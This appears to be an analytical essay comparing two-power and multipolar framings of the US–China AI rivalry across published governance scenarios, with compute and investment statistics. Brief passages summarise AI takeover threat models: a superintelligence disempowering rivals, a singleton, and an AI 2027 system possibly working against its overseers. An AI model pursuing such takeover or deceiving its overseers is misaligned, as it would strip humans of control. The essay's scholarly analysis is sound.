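# Two Powers or Many: US–China and Multipolar Models of the World in AI Governance Scenarios

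## What polarity means and how it enters AI scenarios

Scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence are structured accounts of possible futures. Governments, research institutes and independent writers use them to test plans, explore what could happen and sometimes make predictions. In most published scenarios, the United States and China make the decisions that matter, and other countries are markets, suppliers or bystanders. Scholars of international relations would call such a world bipolar. Since the 1960s they have argued over how a world with two leading powers differs from a world with more.

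The two-state picture starts from the AI industry. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Building them takes a great deal of compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the US models.

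### Scenarios and their axes

Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" (2021) is a single scenario that follows one path in detail. Institutions more often publish a set of scenarios built around questions they cannot answer. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios for policymakers, built from six "critical uncertainties", factors that are both very important to the future of AI and very uncertain. Each uncertainty has an axis that runs between two extreme outcomes (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*).

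The simplest scenario sets cross two axes. The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used "safety and responsibility" for one axis and "inclusion and access" for the other. The four resulting futures are one that achieves both aims, two that each sacrifice one aim for the other, and one that achieves neither. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, varies the speed of AI progress and whether AI development is concentrated in a single dominant actor or spread among several competing ones. It has five core scenarios with two endings each.

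Anything that is not on an axis tends to stay the same in every branch, often including the list of actors. Neither of the OECD's axes concerns who holds power. CFG's axis does, but it runs from one developer to several, so a race between two and a race among six both fall near the same end. The axis alone cannot show whether a third or fourth party would have mattered.

Yet the list of actors determines much of what can happen in a scenario. An actor is a party with a choice to make. If only two governments have choices, there is one relationship and a handful of possible endings: one side wins, the two reach a deal, they fight, or the rivalry drags on. Suppose a third country makes a machine that both governments need. In a two-actor scenario, its exports are a background condition, like the price of electricity. If the third country is an actor, it can sell to both sides, join one of them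 or hold out for better terms, and each choice may lead to an ending that was not possible with two actors.

More actors make a scenario harder to write. Two actors have one relationship to track, while five have ten. Even if each actor chooses only between racing and holding back, there are four possible combinations of choices with two actors and thirty-two with five. Writers who want a readable story therefore have a practical reason to include only two actors, whatever they believe about how power is distributed.

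### What makes a state a pole

A pole is a state, or a union of states acting as one, so powerful that other states must plan around its choices. Polarity is the number of poles in a system. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more.

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard reference, ranked states by their combined score on population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. He held that these capabilities could not be weighed separately, and that common sense was usually enough to count the great powers. He thought their number mattered because it affects how states protect themselves. In a later essay he argued that significant changes come when the number falls to two or one, because with more than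 two great powers, states depend partly on allies for their security.

Critics reply that Waltz's list has no weights, so it doesn't settle whether a rich state with a weak army outranks a poor state with a strong one. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* distinguishes three ways of measuring power. Scholars in Waltz's tradition add up material capabilities of every kind. Hal Brands and Benjamin Zala also count intangibles, such as ideological appeal and whether other states treat a country as a pole. Nuno Monteiro and, to a lesser extent, Barry Posen count military power and regard wealth and technology as the means of sustaining it.

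The article takes the military view of polarity and supports it with historical examples. In 1937 the United States had 35 percent of world manufacturing, against about 14 percent for the Soviet Union, 11 for Germany and 3.5 for Japan, yet scholars describe that period as multipolar. In 1948 Soviet income per head was about 18 percent of the level in the wealthier Western countries, but the post-war world is usually called bipolar because the Soviet military could hold American power in check. By the same measure, the article finds that the world is still unipolar, because only the United States can project force across the globe and China's rise remains largely regional.

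In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". He is counting capability in a single field, so this does not contradict the article. The United States can be the only military pole and one of two poles in AI.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether the number of leading states in one field indicates much about power in general. David Baldwin, whose objection the article discusses, doubted that power carries over from one field to another. An army is seldom useful for negotiating trade or persuading a central bank to move its exchange rate. If Baldwin is right, leading in AI does not mean a state will get its way elsewhere. A country that is not a great power may also have considerable influence over one step of chip production. But AI may be an unusual field. Segal notes that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI better than humans at everything, would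 transform the entire strategic landscape. A state that controlled it could soon lead in most of the things on Waltz's list. A scenario in which two states decide the outcome because they lead in AI therefore depends on an assumption about how general and powerful the technology becomes.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth would drop the all-or-nothing count of poles. They describe the present system as "1 + Y + X", meaning one superpower, a rising China and some number of other great powers. This allows for differences in rank, but the categories are unclear, according to the article.

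### Poles and camps

People also use "bipolar" for a world divided into two camps, which is different from a world with two dominant states. Frank Wayman defined each separately in *Bipolarity and War* (1984). A system is "power bipolar" when two hostile states are so much stronger than the rest that each can defend itself without help. It is "cluster bipolar" when most or all states belong to one of two tight, mutually hostile groups and very few stand between them. Wayman credits Rapkin, Thompson and Christopherson with a similar distinction between bipolarity and bipolarization. The grouping of states into camps is now usually called polarization.

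The number of poles does not fix the number of camps. On Wayman's account, Europe passed through all four combinations in about fifty years:

| | Many intermediaries and cross-cutting ties | Two tight, hostile camps |
|---|---|---|
| **Power spread over several states** | From the First World War to the rise of Hitler | Second World War |
| **Two dominant powers** | Early 1970s | Early 1950s |

The Second World War had two sides, but power was multipolar because Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union depended on one another. In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union still dominated, but trade and looser alliances had blurred the line between their blocs. Wayman's statistics suggest that having two dominant powers and having two tight camps have opposite effects on war, so a scenario writer who treats them as the same thing may draw the wrong lesson from the Cold War.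 Authors also use the labels differently. Wayman calls a system "unipolar" when no states in it are hostile enough to fear each other, whether or not one state dominates.

In AI, polarity is the number of states that can build frontier systems or control their development. Polarization is how far the other states have tied their chips, data centres and models to one side. The United States leads Pax Silica, a grouping of states on AI supply chains, and in July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Joining either may deepen polarization, but it does not make a country a frontier builder. A world with two builders could have two closed blocs, or it could have a large group of states that hedge by keeping useful ties with both so as not to depend on either.

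### The other meaning of "multipolar"

Writers on AI safety use the word differently, largely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasts this with a multipolar scenario, which *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises as one where no single agent takes over the world.

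Bostrom's agents can be states, but later writers tend to mean AI systems. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describe a multipolar scenario as one in which no single "AI or agent" takes over. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a race that ends in one all-powerful AI with a fairly stable balance among many. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, define the terms entirely by how many superintelligences shape the future, with one in a unipolar outcome and several in a multipolar one.

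Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model shows how far this is from a count of states. The first powerful AI needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals (AT). A second AI starts later, by a lag (LT), and needs time to prepare a defence (DT). The outcome is unipolar when the attack comes before the defence is ready:

AT < LT + DT

If the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, a single AI is almost certain to prevail. If the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, the probability drops to about 0.3 percent. The inequality has no term for states, so both AIs could come from the same city.

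Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge several superintelligences safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. A single AI probably won't share them, but in a large population of AIs about a tenth should be on humanity's side, and humans might survive as members of a coalition. The two philosophers concede that lasting conflict among the AIs could undo this benefit. Their argument is about the number of AI systems, so even if it is right, it doesn't support the claim that five AI-building states would be safer than two.

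Polarity among states can differ from polarity among AI systems. If the United States were the only leading state, but several rival US companies ran AI systems of similar strength, none able to overcome the others, the world would be unipolar in states and multipolar in AI systems. The reverse would be true if several strong states pooled their compute in one joint project that produced the only dominant AI. A scenario writer also cannot assume that a company and its home government act as one. Segal describes the frontier laboratories as geopolitical actors in their own right, and recounts how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

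"Multipolar" is also sometimes used more loosely, according to an EA Forum entry on polarity, for any world with more than one centre of power. A rivalry between Washington and Beijing would then be multipolar. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls its plan of deterrence, nonproliferation and containment a "Multipolar Strategy", although the plan echoes the Cold War, the textbook case of bipolarity. Readers of AI scenarios therefore have to check what the author is counting as a pole and whether two poles are enough to make a world multipolar.

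### Middle powers and the dispute over two actors

States outside the leading pair are usually called middle powers. International-relations scholars have never agreed on a definition, but in discussions of AI the term generally means a state with substantial wealth and institutions that does not build frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) loosens the wealth condition by defining an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy AI models, through its market, regional influence or regulation. Kenya and Nigeria qualify because both are drafting demanding requirements for AI providers. The European Union counts as one jurisdiction.

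Schwab and colleagues base the boundary on California's Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Estimates available on 30 July 2026 put the models of Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below that threshold. A single training run above it could therefore move either country out of the category, with little immediate change in its diplomatic weight.

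Segal's middle AI powers are the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. They hope to create a multipolar AI world by gaining an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain, such as energy, data centres, chips or talent. Segal doubts that they will succeed. If frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, the middle powers may never catch up. On that view, a scenario with two actors is a sound simplification because the others could not change the outcome.

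Others argue that the simplification produces the result. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Are We Still Counting Tanks?* objects that unipolar, bipolar and multipolar models all assume that a few powerful states make history and everything else is secondary, and that none of the models sets a precise threshold for which states count as powers. The polarity scholar De Keersmaeker suspects that motive also plays a part, since most of those who see a unipolar world are in the United States, while those who see a multipolar one are spread around the globe.

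Both sides may be wrong to argue over whether other states can catch up. A scenario can safely leave out a state if giving that state choices of its own would change neither the outcome nor the policies the scenario supports. Leaving it out is an error if the state can block, delay or redirect something that Washington or Beijing needs, which it might do without ever training a frontier model. The usual candidates are the EU through its rules, the Gulf states through their data centres and the chip-supplying allies through their exports, though analysts disagree about each of them.

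## Which countries published AI scenarios give a part to

Most published AI scenarios mention more than two countries, but they seldom let a third country make a choice that would change the ending. A British institute, a Taiwanese factory or a European summit may appear, and the US and China either respond to it or proceed without it. This pattern is strongest in scenarios written for American policymakers. Scenarios written for Europeans and for middle powers give other countries more to do, though usually less power over the outcome than one might expect.

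### *AI 2027*

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, a fictional US company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to speed up AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has far less compute. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI researchers into a single effort. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of OpenBrain's best model, and by August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. The story splits into two endings in October, when a committee of OpenBrain managers and US officials must decide whether to keep using a system that may be working against them. Fear of China weighs heavily on their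 decision.

In AI 2027, countries other than the US and China mostly learn about AI advances late. OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it takes "deployment" to mean release outside the company, so Britain learns nothing about the systems that OpenBrain uses internally. In May 2027 America's allies are "out of the loop". In August the White House, wanting goodwill in case of a conflict, gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) some useful information and limited access to Agent-3, a model that OpenBrain surpasses with Agent-4 within weeks.

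Russia tries to steal the same model as China but fails because it started too late and put its spies in the wrong places. It does obtain algorithmic secrets from US companies, but has little use for them without a large AI project of its own. Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80 percent of American AI chips. The Taiwanese government makes no decisions in the scenario. After a leak about Agent-4, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The committee's debate focuses on DeepCent being two months behind, not on these demands.

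The scenario's compute figures allow other countries a larger role than its plot gives them. In August 2027, US companies together have 70 percent of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20 percent, and China has 10 percent. The remaining 20 percent is twice China's share and equal to OpenBrain's, but nobody in the story does anything with it.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives different figures. It counts compute once by owner and once by user, because companies such as Microsoft rent much of theirs to AI developers. Neither count gives the rest of the world a 20 percent share. The US figures in the last two rows below are sums of Dean's estimates for separate companies.

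| Percent of world AI compute, 2027 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the story, August | 70 | 10 | 20, by subtraction |
| Supplement, by owner | 87 | 8 (four largest technology firms) | 5 |
| Supplement, by user | about 76 | about 13 | 11 |

The rest of the world owned 9 percent and used 18 percent at the end of 2024. Dean expects both shares to fall as the leading US developers crowd it out.

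Dean's estimate of China's compute also includes some in third countries. For 2024, it counts everything that China's four largest technology firms own, about 9 percent of the world total, and roughly half of what the rest of the world owns, about another 4.5 percent, for a total of about 14 percent. Much of the second amount is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies probably use it or smuggle the chips home. If the estimate is right, up to a third of China's compute depended on the tolerance of a few other governments. Strict enforcement of US export rules by Malaysia could matter a good deal in a story about a compute race, but the plot doesn't include it.

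Many companies in many countries hold the remaining 20 percent of compute in *AI 2027*, and no one directs it, so it doesn't form another pole. China has less compute but has put nearly all of it to work for DeepCent. Compute alone would not explain China's role either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest US cloud companies. China is an actor in *AI 2027* because its government can merge laboratories, steal a model and threaten Taiwan. By that standard, a country with hardly any compute could also be an actor if it controlled something OpenBrain needed.

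### RAND's eight futures

RAND, a US research organisation that advises policymakers, published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes eight possible results of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. The results differ in whether several actors develop AGI in a close race or one actor leads, and in who gains from it.

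| Who gains | Several developers | One leader |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither; both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The rows measure success by what happens to the United States and its adversaries. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which both sides gain power over everyone else, but covered it under the first two because, they explain, such gains tend to favour one side. For Brazil or Indonesia, the fifth outcome might matter more than the other four.

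Allies have the largest part in the coalition of democracies scenario. Companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, and the United States gains because its allies help it restrict chip exports. The RAND team accepts that Washington does not control the chip supply chain alone and that quarrels among allies could make this future impossible, which gives the allies something close to a veto. They do not have this power in The New '90s, which assumes that the United States has become far less reliant on other countries.

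In Cold War 2, AGI is so expensive that the United States and China crowd out other developers, then compete to tie other countries to their own systems. In Authoritarian Advantage, China spreads its influence through Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared compute. Taiwan is a possible target in Mushroom Cloud Computing. The Corked Bottle begins with a treaty that many countries sign after a serious AI accident, but its tension comes from the United States and China, which both evade the rules while suspecting each other of doing the same. The Wild Frontier has by far the most actors, since AGI becomes cheap enough for many states, companies and even individuals to build, and it is the most chaotic of the eight scenarios.

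Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for their possible impact rather than their probability. They tested the scenarios in 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and warn that the results may reflect any blind spots those experts had.

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, described four ways AI development could go. Governments may agree on an international halt, the United States may run a national project to gain control of the technology, regulators may largely leave companies alone, or rival states may deter each other by threatening sabotage. The halt most clearly needs countries other than the United States and China, because it fails if any capable state continues development.

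### Eight worlds in *Foreign Affairs*

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) derive eight worlds from three questions: whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals will find it easy or hard to copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier or holding back and planning to imitate. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and the framework is openly a tool for US policymakers.

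If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, the result resembles an arms race, and Washington might consider a new Manhattan Project. If the first two conditions hold but China isn't racing, the United States is alone at the frontier for a time. If progress levels off and copying is easy, the contest is mostly about whose systems the rest of the world adopts.

The essay has no axis for what the United States does because it is meant to help the United States decide. It treats China's behaviour as an unknown that Washington has to estimate, and other countries as partners to coordinate with on export controls or markets to reach before China does. Sullivan and Feldman mention that "other powers would not stay idle for long" if the United States reached superintelligence alone, and that in another world some unnamed actor might overtake the United States, but they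 give neither possibility a world of its own.

Their reason is that China is at present America's dominant competitor at the frontier. If other actors emerge, they say, "the matrix would need to adjust to reflect their racing calculus". This narrow exception would admit a third country that began racing to build frontier AI, but not one that refused to sell a machine both racers needed.

### Scenarios about Europe

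The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, gives Europe very different parts in its different scenarios. In its Plateau scenario, AI progress slows and US investment dries up. European governments invest, partly with private money from the Middle East, and a company in one EU country almost matches the leading US and Chinese companies before the end of 2025. In one ending, criminals use a freely available model for a wave of cyberattacks. The United States, the EU and China respond with matching laws against publishing the most powerful models, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers.

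In CFG's Big AI scenario, access to compute largely determines who can build capable systems. A few US companies dominate, China falls behind for lack of hardware and Europe stalls amid internal divisions. CFG writes for the same readers across its scenarios, but it gives Europe an active part when frontier AI is cheap and not when it is expensive.

Europe has the leading part in *Europe 2031*, by Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues (2026). The novella-like story follows Europe's poor handling of AI from the release of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 to March 2031, when Europe has nearly lost the ability to set its own course. An epilogue looks back at the choices still open in June 2026. *Europe 2031* states that its storyline is not a prediction and credits *AI 2027* as a major inspiration. According to the Science Business article *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark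 message about consequences of European inaction*, by the end the United States leads in cognitive AI, China leads in physical AI, and both put pressure on Europe over ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment. Washington also rations Europe's access to compute.

The two stories have similar figures for the US share of compute. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the United States has a little under 70 percent in 2031, China about 15, Europe slightly more than 5 and the rest of the world around 11. Announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil alone would supply almost 24 gigawatts of data centres, more than the 21 gigawatts forecast for Europe. Yet these countries have little part in the plot, which concentrates on Europe.

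A country's share of compute depends on how it is measured. *Europe 2031* uses electrical power, which gives China about 11 percent of today's compute. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, so China's share by computing performance is only about 5 percent. Which compute counts as foreign is also open to dispute. According to a pre-release draft of the forecast, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that 87 percent of compute in 2026 is in the United States and only about 2 percent is outside the United States and China. It also projected that the two countries would have practically all compute by the end of the decade. Juijn and colleagues rejected the assumption that all Western compute would be in the United States, and the published version of their forecast omits the comparison.

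### Carnegie's four worlds for middle powers

Researchers in Washington have also written a scenario set for the countries that other sets leave in the background. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, begins with an episode from June 2026. Anthropic had announced that it would extend access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version, but later withdrew the order. The order briefly put allies in the position they are in about a year later in *AI 2027*, when they lose sight of the best models.

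Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy build four worlds by varying how fast the frontier advances and the size of the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading models are than free or inexpensive substitutes.

Fast progress and a large premium produce Chokepoint World. One company or a small group develops systems that others cannot easily copy. The United States keeps its lead in chips, the gap between US and Chinese systems widens, and US security agencies press for tighter limits on who may use the best models. Allies may lobby for tiered access, especially for their governments. A middle power's best option may be to supply something the frontier developers need, so that the US government has a reason not to cut off its access.

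Judging by its name, Tiered Access seems to be a slower version of the same dependence, in which the best systems are clearly better than the rest and their suppliers decide who gets them and on what terms. Being a valuable partner still helps a country a lot, but a country that loses access has more time to respond.

If the premium is small, being cut off from the best AI does a country much less harm, because it can get something almost as good cheaply. Its position then depends on how well it uses AI. Adopt for Advantage fits slow progress, when companies and public services can gain an edge by adopting AI early. Transform or Die fits fast progress, when an economy that changes too slowly could soon fall far behind. In either case, a government would do better to spend on adoption than on an expensive national model that is no better than one it could download.

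Because governments do not know which scenario will occur, the Carnegie researchers look for policies that work in several. They conclude that control of a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost all scenarios, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Some governments prefer to build their own models, pool resources with others or bet on a different kind of AI. The researchers cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a large bet that succeeded.

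Middle powers have many decisions to make in this framework, but they are responding to conditions largely set by the United States and China and have little control over either axis. Frontier developers have the most influence on the speed of progress. The premium depends on how well US companies protect their methods, how strictly the US government limits exports, and how close the alternatives come. Chinese developers also have a large influence on the premium because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

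### The casts compared

A country in a scenario may have decisions to make without being able to change the outcome for anyone else. The table therefore sorts countries into three groups: those whose choices shape the wider outcome, those that mainly respond, and those that appear as targets, suppliers or markets. It covers *AI 2027* up to the point where the endings diverge, and CFG's Plateau and Big AI scenarios.

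| Scenario set | Choices shape the wider outcome | Mainly respond | Targets, suppliers or markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | United States, China | Five Eyes allies, European states, India, Israel, Russia | Taiwan |
| Pavel and colleagues | United States, China; allies in one future; many states and private groups in The Wild Frontier | Other signatories of the treaty in The Corked Bottle | Taiwan, Latin America, Africa, Middle East |
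| Sullivan and Feldman | United States, China | US allies and partners | Countries adopting US or Chinese systems |
| CFG | United States; China and the EU in Plateau | EU and China in Big AI | Middle Eastern investors |
| *Europe 2031* | United States, China | Europe, whose choices mostly decide its own fate | ASML; data-centre sites in the Gulf, India and elsewhere |
| Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy | United States; China through cheaper models | Middle powers | Supply-chain states, which may turn their position into leverage |

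The countries that scenarios leave out are harder to tabulate. The Gulf states and South Korea play no part in the plot of *AI 2027* before it splits into two endings, although South Korea's SK Hynix is the main supplier of advanced memory in Dean's supplement. African and Latin American governments make almost no decisions in any of these scenario sets.

### Why writers settle on two actors

Few scenario writers explain their choice of actors, and those who do give modest reasons. Sullivan and Feldman picked China because it is the main competitor today. Pavel and colleagues chose their questions partly because their interviewees kept raising them and partly because US policy can influence the answers. Juijn and colleagues say they deliberately concentrated on European sovereignty because Europe needs influence before it can do anything else, including reduce the risks of AI.

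Other explanations come from writing about international relations in general. The Heinrich Böll Foundation complained that models of polarity treat most of the world as secondary, and De Keersmaeker suspected that scholars' views of polarity depend on where they live. Applied to AI scenarios, both are inferences about what the writers had in mind, so they have to be tested against the scenarios themselves.

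Simplicity accounts for some of the pattern. Sullivan and Feldman say that two-way choices make planning easier. Asking whether one more country was racing would double their eight worlds to sixteen, and the National Security Council would need a plan for each. A wider view of one region also leaves less space for other subjects. Critics of *Europe 2031*, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, complain that it ignores AI safety, and its writers accept that they only touch on many other parts of the transition. But simplicity explains only why a scenario includes few countries, not which ones it includes, since a two-actor scenario could pair the United States with Taiwan.

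Another possibility is that writers expect AI to improve too fast for any other country to catch up. This fits *AI 2027* well, since by September 2027 OpenBrain's systems make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, three months of diplomacy would leave time for thirteen years' worth of progress, unless the research hit a limit first. A country that had yet to build its data centres would have no time to become a competitor.

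The same speed should make countries that already hold a chokepoint more important, because the leaders would have no time to replace them. The Carnegie researchers reach roughly this conclusion, and it is why Taiwan is so exposed in *AI 2027*. Fast progress is a better reason to expect few builders of frontier AI than to give only those builders any decisions. It also can't explain why China is the only rival with an axis in the *Foreign Affairs* essay, where four of the eight worlds never reach superintelligence. CFG's scenarios suggest that cost may matter more than speed, since Europe's part shrinks as compute becomes more important.

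Several of these works draw on the Cold War. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, introduces the race as mainly between the United States and China and includes papers on its relationship to the nuclear revolution. Officials in *AI 2027* look to nuclear treaties as a model for an AI agreement, and one of the RAND futures described by Pavel and colleagues is called Cold War 2. But nuclear history could just as easily suggest more than two powers. Pavel and colleagues compare another future, The Wild Frontier, to the fear in the 1960s that many countries would soon have nuclear weapons, and a third, Mushroom Cloud Computing, to Japan's reasons for attacking Pearl Harbor. They seem to have chosen the history to suit each future, so the Cold War is probably not the source of their two actors.

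Where writers live does not reliably predict which countries they give a part to. The British politician Tugendhat also sees two dominant nations in *The New Bipolar World of AI*, partly because he defines sovereignty as a country's ability to design, train, run and protect its own advanced AI systems, which rules out almost every country. The Carnegie researchers work for an American institution but wrote about middle powers.

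The intended readership explains more. RAND measures outcomes by what happens to the United States because its report is for American policymakers. Sullivan and Feldman do much the same, and Tugendhat's essay appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*. The two European sets and the Carnegie article give other countries decisions to make because their readers face those decisions. But readership mostly determines whose problems a scenario is about, and has less effect on which countries the writers think are powerful. *Europe 2031* has a European cast, but the United States and China still decide most of what happens to it.

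The remaining factor is what the writers believe power in AI consists of. They rarely test these beliefs by changing one country's behaviour and holding everything else constant. The alternative forecast for the epilogue of Europe 2031 comes close. In it, a determined European policy raises Europe's share of compute in 2031 from about 5 percent to 15. The US share falls by about 9 percentage points, and China's falls by about 1.5, to roughly 13.5 percent. Europe would then host slightly more compute than China, although US companies would own part of it. Whether that would make Europe an actor depends on who could decide how the chips were used.

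## The case for modelling two powers

The case for scenarios in which only two governments make real decisions begins with how much of the AI industry is in the United States and China. Proponents usually add that the leaders' advantage will grow, and that other countries will have access to the best models only as long as a leading government allows it.

### How concentrated the industry is

The most familiar figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled a dataset of large chip clusters used for AI. The United States had about 75 percent of the dataset's total performance and China had 15 percent. Segal cites the same shares, dated May 2025, in calling the AI world bipolar. The dataset includes only the clusters that researchers could find, which *US vs China*, a website that compiles data on the rivalry, estimates at 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance.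 The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data on China as a lower bound, because little information about Chinese computing infrastructure is public.

The research organisation Epoch AI gives a broader estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026. It estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. China's share did not necessarily fall between the two estimates, since one covers large clusters at a single date and the other covers several years of chip deliveries.

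Smuggling makes China's share harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used chip from the US company Nvidia. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. But even if China's share were double the October estimate of 10 percent, China would have less than a third as much compute as the United States.

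The gap is smaller for models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. Epoch AI's researchers choose these models by hand, for reasons such as technical advances or frequent citation, so the list does not include every model released.

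Stanford HAI reports that model output fell in every major region in 2025, although Segal's figures for 2024, 40 US models and 15 Chinese ones, make it look as if Chinese output doubled in a year. The 2024 count has probably grown since Segal's figures came out, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database.

A count of models also gives a small model the same weight as a very large one. The writer Dror Poleg instead added up the estimated computing used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

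Investment is more lopsided. According to AI Index figures reproduced in *US vs China*, private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures leave out government spending, so they probably understate China's effort.

The two countries also employ 70 percent of the world's top machine-learning researchers, according to *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. China trains close to half of the top researchers, and the United States has long attracted many of the best from around the world. But Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. As a result, China and other countries may keep more of the researchers they train.

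### Turning shares into a number of powers

One way to summarise such figures is the effective number of powers. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament, and economists use a close relative of it to measure how concentrated a market is. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one country's share, written as a fraction. Two equal countries give exactly 2, and five equal countries give 5. Squaring makes small shares count for very little. For the supercomputer data from May 2025, with the rest of the world treated as a single country:

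N = 1 / (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²) = 1 / 0.595 ≈ 1.7

Splitting the last 10 percent among ten equal countries barely changes the answer, from 1.68 to 1.71.

| Measure | United States | China | Others | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 1.7 |
| AI compute since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 9 | 2.3 |
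| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | left out | 1.1 |

The range in the second row depends on whether the others are treated as one country or ten equal ones. The investment figure would be somewhat higher if it included other countries.

None of these numbers comes near 3, which supports leaving third countries out. But an effective number close to 2 does not show that there are two powers. If one country had 72 percent of the world's compute and 28 others had 1 percent each, the formula would give 1.9, although only one country would stand out. In the table, China's share is lower in the second row than in the first, yet the effective number is higher because the rest of the world has more. *Europe 2031* forecasts compute shares for 2031 that also give about 1.9, with China at only 15 percent.

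### The one-power reading

The data on compute therefore also support a model with one AI power. A scenario writer who leaves out Europe because its share is small needs another reason to include China, whose share is a fifth or a seventh of America's. Scholars who measure polarity by military power already regard the United States as the only pole.

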